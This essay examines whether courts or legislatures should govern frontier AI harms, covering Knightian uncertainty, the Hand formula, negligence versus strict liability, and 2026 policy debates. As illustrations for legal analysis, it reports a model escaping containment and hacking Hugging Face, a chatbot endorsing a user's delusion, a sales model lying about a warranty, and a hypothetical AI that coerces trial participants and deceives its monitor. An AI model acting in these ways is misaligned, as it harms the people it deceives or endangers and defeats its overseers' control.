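# Known risks and unforeseeable harms from frontier AI: should courts or legislatures decide?

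## Priceable risks, unforeseeable harms, and the two ways of making law

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their day. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People use them to write software, get advice and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Some of the resulting harms are familiar, and a company with good records can estimate how often they will happen and what they will cost. Other harms may take a form that no reasonable person could have anticipated when the company decided to train or release the model. Many dangers fall in between, because experts and the companies themselves have described them but nobody knows how likely they are. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about who should make the rules for those cases. Courts decide disputes after someone has suffered harm, whereas legislatures can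 impose duties beforehand.

In the United States, both courts and legislatures have begun to act on frontier AI. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls pre-release regulation of frontier models "anemic". That leaves most of the regulating to tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them. Courts are now hearing the first large batch of tort suits over these models, several of them about suicides. California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and California and New York have passed statutes that require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents.

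Frontier AI makes the choice harder than most new technologies do because the models change faster than evidence about their harms builds up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

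### Risk and uncertainty

Most later discussion starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for situations where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

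Knight uses the champagne trade as an example. Producers cannot tell which bottle will burst next, but a nearly constant share burst every year, so they treat breakage as a cost, like labour, and pass it on to the buyer. Fire losses are similarly predictable for an insurer that pools many buildings, even though a single owner cannot predict anything useful about one house. By contrast, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can make an estimate, and even form an opinion of how good it is, but he has no set of sufficiently similar factories from which to work out his chance of being wrong.

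Knight qualified his distinction between risk and uncertainty in two ways that matter for AI. He thought the difference was one of degree, since no two buildings are quite alike and no business decision is entirely without precedent. He also noticed that people express their opinions about unique events as fractions, which look like probabilities but aren't based on a record of similar cases. A 5 percent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief of this kind, and an insurer could not use it the way it uses a fire table.

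A priceable risk is one whose probability and size people know well enough for an insurer, a company or a court to put a figure on it. Insurance scholars apply a similar test: the criteria in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which go back to work by Berliner in 1982, include whether anyone can assess the probability and severity of the loss. The arithmetic behind this is simple. In the basic insurance model that Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, set out, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

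X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. The expected total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. An insurer therefore needs some idea of how often the event happens and how bad it is, and it must first know what the event is.

Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI goes beyond Knight's account on that last requirement. A regulator reviewing a new drug knows to look for liver damage but not how often it will occur. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so there is no complete set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Knight mentioned the unimagined kind only in passing, as "occurrences so revolutionary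 and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

### Four cases

Discussions of AI risk often run together four situations that the law may need to treat differently.

Some harms, as in the champagne case, are of a known type and have known odds. Bengio and colleagues report that current models sometimes make up information, write faulty code or give misleading advice. Suppose an airline uses such a model to answer customers. It can sample the conversations, count the wrong answers about refunds and add up what they cost. After enough conversations, it can budget for these errors as a cost of doing business. The estimate holds only while the system stays much the same, so the airline has to count again when it adopts a new version of the model.

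Helping someone build a biological weapon is a known type of harm from AI, but nobody knows how likely an attack is. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such a weapon. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to them. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the exercise leaves open whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or another use for the model. Models have also improved enormously since then, and even careful measurements soon apply only to systems that few people still use.

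Sometimes a known type of harm happens in an unexpected way. Ramakrishnan describes a chatbot that endorses a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is conspiring to kill him, after which he kills her. A December 2025 complaint against OpenAI in California makes similar allegations. Killing is a familiar harm in law, but this route to it was new. A developer worried about violence might well have tested whether its model would explain how to make a weapon, but not whether it would endorse a delusion like this one. After the first complaint, later developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen such a harm.

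Nobody can give a true example of an unknown type of harm in advance, because describing the harm turns it into a known type with unknown odds. One can only describe a situation in which such a harm might arise. A developer tests a model for every hazard on its list and releases it, users find a use that nobody had thought of, and that use causes a loss that fits none of those hazards. Developers have reason to expect surprises, since new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, but expecting some kind of surprise is very different from foreseeing a particular harm.

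| Case | AI example | Could a reasonable developer foresee it? | Can anyone price it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known type, known odds | Wrong answers to an airline's customers | Yes | Yes |
| Known type, unknown odds | Help with a biological weapon | Yes | No |
| Known type, unexpected path | A killing after a chatbot endorsed a delusion | Depends how specific the foresight must be | Not until claims build up |
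| Unknown type | A loss outside every list of hazards | No | No |

The last two columns differ because "foreseeable" and "priceable" are separate tests. Foreseeability is a legal test of whether a reasonable person in the developer's position should have anticipated the harm at the time, though how precisely they should have anticipated it is much disputed. Whether a risk is priceable depends on data. An AI catastrophe can therefore be foreseeable without being priceable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the industry has acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and that legislators in several states have moved to write such risks into law. A company that has publicly warned of a danger can hardly call it unforeseeable afterwards, but its warning does not establish how likely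 the harm is.

The size of a potential loss can also make it hard to insure, even if its probability is known exactly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and treats anything much larger as nearly uninsurable.

The two tests also affect each other. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) argues that some AI harms are not legally foreseeable, and that investors and users cannot calculate their exposure because nobody can predict how courts would treat those harms. On this view, a company could know its model's failure rate precisely and still be unable to estimate what it will owe. Foreseeability also depends partly on how much effort has gone into predicting harms. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) points out that people cannot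 instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that the parties who could learn to do so, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to learn.

### Tort law in outline

Tort law determines when a person or company that has caused harm must pay for it. American judges have made most of it case by case, and each of the 50 states has its own version. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that shows how the parts of tort law fit together. To test what a new model can do, researchers at an AI company prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes extensive property damage.

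The owner of a ruined machine who sues for negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, has to establish four things:

- Duty. The company owed her reasonable care. People and companies generally owe this to anyone whose body or property their activities foreseeably put at risk.
- Breach. The company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, perhaps by running the test on a machine with an internet connection.
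- Causation. The failure led to her loss. She has to show that this worm, and not some other fault, ruined the machine.
- Damages. She suffered a loss that courts compensate. Injury and property damage qualify readily, while claims for purely financial or emotional harm succeed only in narrow circumstances.

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to Ramakrishnan.

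Under strict liability she would not have to prove breach, because the company would have to pay however careful it had been. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and another who keeps a pet tiger. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous. To decide whether a new activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts are generally quite hesitant to add new activities to the category.

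Products liability, which covers makers and sellers of defective products, is only partly strict. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a single badly made item in an otherwise sound batch. For design defects, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law, which judges treat as influential guidance, moved to weighing risks against benefits, an approach closer to negligence. Whether any of this applies to AI models is unsettled, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

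### The Hand formula

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care, and the best-known American attempt to define that standard is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier with five other barges, struck a tanker whose propeller punctured its hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving the barge unattended.

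Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the loss it would prevent, discounted by the odds. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and left it to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand put no figure on any of the three variables. He reasoned from the short January days, the wartime traffic and the constant shifting of barges in that part of the harbour, all of which a judge could grasp without statistics.

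Suppose a frontier developer can spend 2 million dollars on a precaution against a possible loss of 500 million, and assume for simplicity that the precaution would prevent the loss entirely. If the probability of the loss is 1 percent, the expected loss is 5 million dollars and the developer must take the precaution. Below 0.4 percent, the expected loss is less than the cost of the precaution, so the developer need not take it. The formula can work without an exact probability. If all anyone knows is that the probability lies between 1 and 10 percent, reasonable care still includes the precaution.

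But suppose the odds may lie anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percent. The expected loss then ranges from $50,000 to $50 million, and because the cost of the precaution falls well inside that range, the formula gives no answer. Taking a middle value does not help, because different averages lead to opposite results. The ordinary average is about 5 percent, which gives an expected loss of $25 million and makes the developer negligent. The geometric mean, a natural choice when the ends of the range differ a thousandfold, is about 0.32 percent, which gives $1.6 million and clears the developer. A jury would still have to reach a verdict, but on some basis other than the formula. The formula is even less useful for an unknown type of harm, since there is neither a P nor an L to enter.

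### Adjudication and legislation

Adjudication makes law by deciding particular disputes after the event, and each decision guides later ones. Legislation makes law by enacting general rules, usually before the cases they govern arise. In *Prentis v. Atlantic Coast Line Co* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that courts enforce liabilities on past or present facts under existing law, while legislation changes conditions for the future. On that view, a state commission is legislating when it fixes railroad rates, whatever kind of body it is.

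In practice, the line between the two ways of making law is less clear. Judges deciding a tort case often make a new rule and apply it to the defendant in front of them. *Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon, 2024) describes how American agencies have had wide latitude since a 1947 Supreme Court decision to develop policy through individual cases as well as general rules.

Courts and legislatures have both dealt with harm from companion chatbots. In February 2024 a 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after forming an intense emotional bond with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, and in 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it and four related suits. California's legislature passed a statute in 2025 that lets people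 sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

Garcia filed the court case. A court cannot choose its subjects, and it cannot rule until an injured person finds a lawyer and sues. Legislators can take up a danger before it has hurt anyone, but they can also do nothing about it for years.

Courts and legislatures also work from different information. A court hears a great deal about one event. Each side can compel the other to hand over documents, so a judge may see conversation logs and internal emails that no legislator has read. The judge may also hear from expert witnesses whom the parties have chosen and paid. A legislature hears from companies, researchers, campaigners and lobbyists about many possible harms, including some that have not happened, but it seldom gets detailed evidence about a particular failure.

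A judgment binds the parties, and if an appeals court gives reasons, the courts beneath it must follow them. A settlement like Garcia's binds only those who sign it and sets no precedent. California's statute applies to every company within its terms, including those that have never been sued.

A court judges a defendant's past conduct, although its ruling may lead other companies to change theirs. A statute normally governs conduct from the day it takes effect. Its drafters have to describe in advance the harms they mean to cover, which they cannot do for an unknown type of harm.

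There are four positions on who should decide the cases between priceable risk and unforeseeable harm. The first is to have courts apply negligence law, because they can adapt the standard of care to each new kind of accident. The second is to have courts impose strict liability, so that developers pay for the harm they cause even if nobody can prove carelessness. The third is ex ante regulation, in which legislatures impose duties such as testing, reporting or approval before any harm occurs. Its supporters argue that a lawsuit after a catastrophe may come too late, or that the company may be unable to pay. The fourth is to have legislatures write the liability rules, including who must prove what and who must carry insurance, and have courts apply them case by case.

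## The case for leaving frontier AI harms to courts and negligence law

Most scholars who write about AI and tort law want to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, makes the fullest case for keeping it. He argues that frontier models have so many uses and users that a rule built around one kind of harm or transaction will miss a great deal, while the duty to take reasonable care is not limited in this way. But he thinks judges need to extend negligence law in two places, and he concludes that liability will not be enough without regulation before harm occurs.

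### A duty without a list of harms

The duty of care already applies to dangerous conduct that no legislator has thought to name in a statute.

Products liability, which many scholars would extend to AI, is narrower than negligence because it applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. Some of the most dangerous things a frontier developer does involve no sale. Suppose an employee steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and uses them to kill many people. The victims' families have no products liability claim, but they can sue in negligence and argue that the developer guarded the weights carelessly. They could cite *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognised that someone who possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a case in which a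 foreign adversary intercepts a model on its way to a government laboratory for classified tests.

Negligence also covers internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company and products liability doesn't apply. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Products liability also doesn't cover many open releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

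Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, doubts that the breadth of negligence law will help with AI behaviour that nobody understands. He argues that a court applying negligence looks for a precaution the defendant should have taken, but some AI failures come from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. If no precaution would have worked, the developer was not negligent and the victim gets no compensation.

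Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also searched for an AI developer that had claimed in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

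Negligence law is a good answer where the developer knew, or should have known, that a substantial risk remained, as when a company sees its model behave erratically in testing and releases it anyway. It is a much weaker answer for a type of harm that nobody had imagined, because the jury would have no known risk to weigh against the benefits of release.

### Benefits that nobody pays the developer for

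Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to withhold products that do more good than harm. A developer captures only part of the value its model creates, since users get more value than they pay for and other people benefit without paying at all. But strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm the model causes.

One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, using invented figures, that the answers are worth $20 million a year to users, who pay the developer $1 million for them, and that a few users harm themselves with the information, at a cost of $5 million. Society is $15 million better off if the model answers. But under strict liability the developer earns $1 million and pays out $5 million, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court can treat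 refusal as a precaution and apply the Hand formula. The burden of refusing is the $20 million of value that users would lose, which is more than the $5 million of harm it would prevent, so the developer was not negligent, owes nothing, and can let the model keep answering.

The same reasoning applies to misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a crypto wallet and empty it. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay, yet a general rule of strict liability would require it.

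Weil replies that if some kinds of AI development do good that the market does not reward, governments should support them with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for all the harm they cause. In 2018 the economist Steven Shavell argued more generally that strict liability combined with subsidies is better in principle than negligence, because it also gives people a reason to do less of a risky activity, however carefully they do it.

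Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about whether to discuss doses. Even with a $30 million grant, the developer in the example would still save $4 million by refusing. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would change the decision, and an agency would need a great deal of expertise to set thousands of such payments. No legislature is likely to create the scheme soon.

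He is right about the grant, but negligence law still requires someone to value the benefits, and it gives that task to a jury. The jury has to estimate what the answers were worth to millions of absent users while a bereaved family sits in the courtroom. Ramakrishnan accepts that juries will sometimes get this wrong and that fear of error could make developers too cautious. He proposes that judges dismiss more of these claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. Developers would then depend on judges to recognise which capabilities are valuable.

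There is some evidence that liability can suppress useful products. Ramakrishnan thinks exposure to lawsuits, including strict products liability suits, probably drove vaccines from the market or cut their production. Vaccine research flourished after legislation shielded manufacturers. The example supports his point about incentives, although the recovery came from legislation, not negligence law.

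A supporter of strict liability could fall back on a narrower rule that applies only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing new pathogens could plausibly count as one, and that sending emails efficiently could not. He finds the cases in between harder. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is very dangerous, but it is less clear how to classify one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, so a court drawing the line would make the same judgment it makes in negligence cases. He adds that publishing a model with strong hacking skills may sometimes help defenders more than attackers. These are good reasons to keep cyber capabilities under negligence, but they have less force against a rule limited to pathogen design, where the line is easier to draw and fewer members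 of the public would lose anything useful.

### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when a catastrophe would bankrupt them. Under strict liability, a company has no reason to limit the damage from an accident that would bankrupt it anyway. Under negligence, taking extra care may persuade a jury that it isn't liable.

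He gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programmes. The table's last column adds each programme's cost to the developer's own expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the $5 billion the developer could lose.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected cost if always liable |
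|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it costs the least overall. If courts instead apply negligence and would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer chooses the advanced programme, since it can spend $50 million and owe no damages.

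However, the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, because spending another $150 million would reduce expected harm by another $800 million. If courts enforce that standard, the developer compares $200 million with $60 million and returns to the basic programme. Negligence does add an incentive, as Ramakrishnan says, but on his figures it improves the developer's choice only if courts accept less care than the formula requires.

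### Financial and emotional harm

The first gap Ramakrishnan finds in negligence law is that the duty of care seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. Victims of serious wrongdoing can often rely on other parts of the law, such as fraud, but these usually depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. A model is not a legal person, and its developer may have had no idea what it was telling customers, so someone a model defrauds may have nobody to sue. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

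Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin name the underlying difficulty in the title of their 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. If a system has no intentions, a rule that depends on intention is poorly suited to the harm the system causes, but a court can still ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin favour negligence for its flexibility, and Ramakrishnan counts them among the few scholars who have defended it for AI.

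To fix this, he proposes that judges widen the duty of care by borrowing from the law of intentional torts and crimes. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be unlawful if the agents were legal persons.

Suppose a heating company uses a frontier model to sell boilers online. A customer asks whether the ten-year guarantee covers parts. The model has the terms, which exclude parts, but it learned in training that reassuring answers lead to sales, and it tells her that parts are covered. She buys a boiler for $6,000. When it fails, the heating company has gone out of business, so she sues the model's developer.

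Under current law, the customer probably loses on duty because her loss is purely financial, however carelessly the developer trained the model. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the judge would ask whether a human salesperson who did the same thing would have committed fraud. A salesperson who knowingly lied about the terms to make a sale would have committed fraud, so the developer would owe the customer a duty.

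She would still have to prove the other elements of negligence. She might show that a reasonable developer would have tested whether its model lies to close a sale, and that the test would have led it to fix the problem. If the developer ran good tests and acted on the results, she would lose. Under vicarious liability, which some scholars prefer, the developer would be liable for the model's conduct as an employer is for an employee's, even if the developer itself had taken reasonable care.

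The comparison with human wrongdoing limits the new duty. If the model misread an ambiguous guarantee, a human in its place would have made an honest mistake, and the developer would owe nothing. But a judge may struggle to distinguish a lie from a mistake in a system without intentions. The best available evidence would probably be external, such as whether the model had the correct terms and whether its errors consistently favoured the seller.

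Ramakrishnan suggests courts could also base a duty on clear expectations of safety. He gives the example of a chatbot that draws a child into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress. Parents and children can reasonably expect a chatbot not to do this, however the law would classify the same conduct by a human.

### Proving that the developer was careless

The second gap concerns proof of breach. Ramakrishnan thinks a model sometimes behaves so badly that its victim should not need further evidence of carelessness. He expects that most such plaintiffs could find that evidence if they tried. But they would have to pay lawyers and experts to go through the developer's testing records, and the cost and uncertainty would lower their settlements and keep some from suing at all.

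Courts have a doctrine for similar cases called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a man in the street. Barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the accident was enough evidence for a jury to find negligence. Products liability has a similar doctrine for products that malfunction.

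Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine for AI. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of breach, and the jury could find for either side. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

He offers several ways to define a malfunction. Courts could ask whether the behaviour would have been an intentional tort or a crime if a human had done it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions for the model. Some developers publish these intentions in detail, so a court could compare the behaviour with them. Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in early products liability law.

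In the earlier case of the son who killed his mother after a chatbot endorsed his delusions, ordinary negligence law would require her estate to show what the developer did wrong, perhaps by finding that it had skipped a test for this kind of conversation. Under the proposed doctrine, the estate could start with the chat logs. Endorsing a plainly psychotic belief violates any reasonable expectation of safety, so the judge would let the jury decide. The developer could answer with its test results and evidence of the safeguards it had built, and the jury might believe it.

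The estate would also have to prove that the developer's carelessness led to the killing. Weil sees this as another obstacle, because models are so opaque that nobody may be able to say whether an extra test would have changed what this model did. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

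The doctrine would not apply to every wrong answer. If a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, the patient would need ordinary evidence of carelessness. This would let developers keep offering useful services that sometimes make mistakes.

The barrel analogy is imperfect because a dealer has only a few barrels near the window, while a popular model holds an enormous number of conversations. If a model holds 100 million conversations a day and endorses a dangerous delusion in one of every 10 million, it does so ten times a day. A careful developer might produce a model with that failure rate, so a single terrible transcript is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. The milder version of the doctrine allows for this, because the developer can tell the jury about the failure rate and what it did to lower it. If the burden were reversed, a careful developer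 might lose because it could not explain the failure, which would be close to strict liability.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges another drawback. When plaintiffs have to prove carelessness, they uncover internal documents that regulators and the public would otherwise never see. If they can reach a jury more easily, they have less reason to look for those documents. He expects them to keep looking anyway, because evidence of bad conduct can win them punitive damages, and the early chatbot suits already make detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

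### The claim that existing law is enough

Ramakrishnan wants judges to develop negligence law, but he also wants regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is much more sceptical of new legislation. He argues that tort, contract and criminal law are general enough to govern AI, as they governed earlier technologies. He finds that people have repeatedly marvelled at a new technology, then feared it, then legislated, from the printing press to ChatGPT. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information needed to write good rules, and that the largest companies have the strongest incentive to shape the rules. Agency rules, he adds, are so burdensome to change that they tend to stay in place after the technology has moved on.

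Dickinson wants changes to the law to be rare, modest and general, and he prefers judges to make them gradually, so his view is compatible with Ramakrishnan's repairs. But the boiler case counts against his claim that "Fraud is still fraud". When a model deceives the customer, existing fraud law may give her no claim against anyone who can pay. She would then have to hope that a judge extends negligence law in time for her case.

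The idea that existing law is enough became prominent in American politics in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied in a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that if they were frightened of their own models, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending they needed an approval process "that supersedes product liability", since the prospect of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack already gave them a motive to be careful. Three days later, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*, he said that developers would be liable if problems arose and that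 new regulation was unnecessary.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seems to want no new rules for now, without ruling them out on principle. Сизов (2026), in *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, reported that Huang told a conference in September that safety is an engineering problem, that market forces already discourage companies from releasing unsafe products, and that no new laws or rules are needed. About a week later, Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, reported that Huang had pointed to civil and criminal liability for rogue agents and was not opposed to regulation as such.

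Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also says that existing law applies to AI companies. In a post on 13 September, she argued that releasing AI agents without adequate safeguards could already count as an unfair or deceptive practice under federal law (The Tribune, *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products*). But in an opinion article, *Slippery slop*, she writes that "Congress will need to legislate" and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. When a radio host asked whether lawsuits might take too long, she conceded that they could (WBOI, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026).

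This disagreement is easy to miss because both sides use the same language. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, complains that some people on the "technolibertarian right" treat a good argument for liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wants both liability and regulation. He also quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who proposed making AI companies liable instead of giving them the antitrust exemption their leaders had requested. Hawley's proposal doesn't show what he thinks of regulation.

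Advocates of existing law also favor different laws. Sacks relies on product liability, Khan adds consumer protection and criminal law, which public officials enforce, and Ramakrishnan relies mainly on negligence. In Europe, relying on product liability leads to a stricter regime, because the European Union's strict rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

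Old laws can also be a poor fit for new problems. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare relying on them to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. In one of their examples, officials used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They want Congress to create an expert agency instead. Their criticism is weaker against negligence than against export controls, because judges developed the duty of care as a general standard, not for any one industry.

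Whether existing law covers the Hugging Face hack depends on which law is applied. Sacks cited the hack as a reason for developers to value reliability, but the model was running inside OpenAI, so on Ramakrishnan's account product liability would not apply. Negligence could apply if the hack caused a loss that courts compensate. Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), the Manhattan Institute's research director, prefers ordinary tort law to a new regulator. Townhall's *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026) reports that when he discussed the incident in September, he explained that there is no tort case without actual damages. A developer whose model escapes and happens to do little harm may therefore owe nothing, even if the same carelessness could have led to a disaster.

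## The case for strict liability that also charges for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes that if a model does modest harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, its developer should pay compensation for the harm and a further sum for the risk of the catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

The economic argument is that developers and their customers receive most of the benefit of a more capable model, while strangers bear most of the risk. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company expects to gain $50 billion. At $10 million per life, a figure American agencies use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion.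 The company therefore has a financial incentive to take the gamble even though the expected harm exceeds its expected gain.

Governments often tax such costs, and Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax, but he prefers lawsuits for AI for two reasons. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a government would not know what to tax. Victims of an AI accident, unlike victims of climate change, can also often identify the system that hurt them.

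### Paying without fault

Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applies. He objects to negligence mainly because courts usually ask how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether it was worth doing. Weil observes that when a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip justified the danger to other people. He expects that courts would also fail to examine a developer's decision to train a model it does not understand, though Ramakrishnan expects them to examine it.

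Strict liability would also shorten the victim's case. She would have to show that the model caused her injury, but not which careless act by the developer was to blame.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) also argues that strict liability encourages safety research. Reasonable care requires a developer to adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it followed every established practice, so it has a reason to invent better ones or delay a release until they exist.

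Strict liability alone does little about disasters that would bankrupt the company. Weil would have courts add punitive damages to compensation in near-miss cases, where the company can still pay, to charge it for the risk of such a disaster.

### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it fools a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

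The company never wanted its system to behave this way. It was lucky in one sense, because a system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its misbehaviour until it could do far more damage. Weil argues that the company could not have been confident beforehand that any failure would be small.

He supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that the jury finds the deployment carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The award then works out as follows:

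- Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Expected loss from the catastrophe: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
- Punitive damages for each participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

Each participant receives $20.1 million, and the company pays $2.01 billion. If it had expected to pay only compensation, it would have had no financial reason to spend more than $10 million to prevent the episode.

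Most models cause several kinds of harm, and some say more than others about the danger of a catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the money among plaintiffs:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

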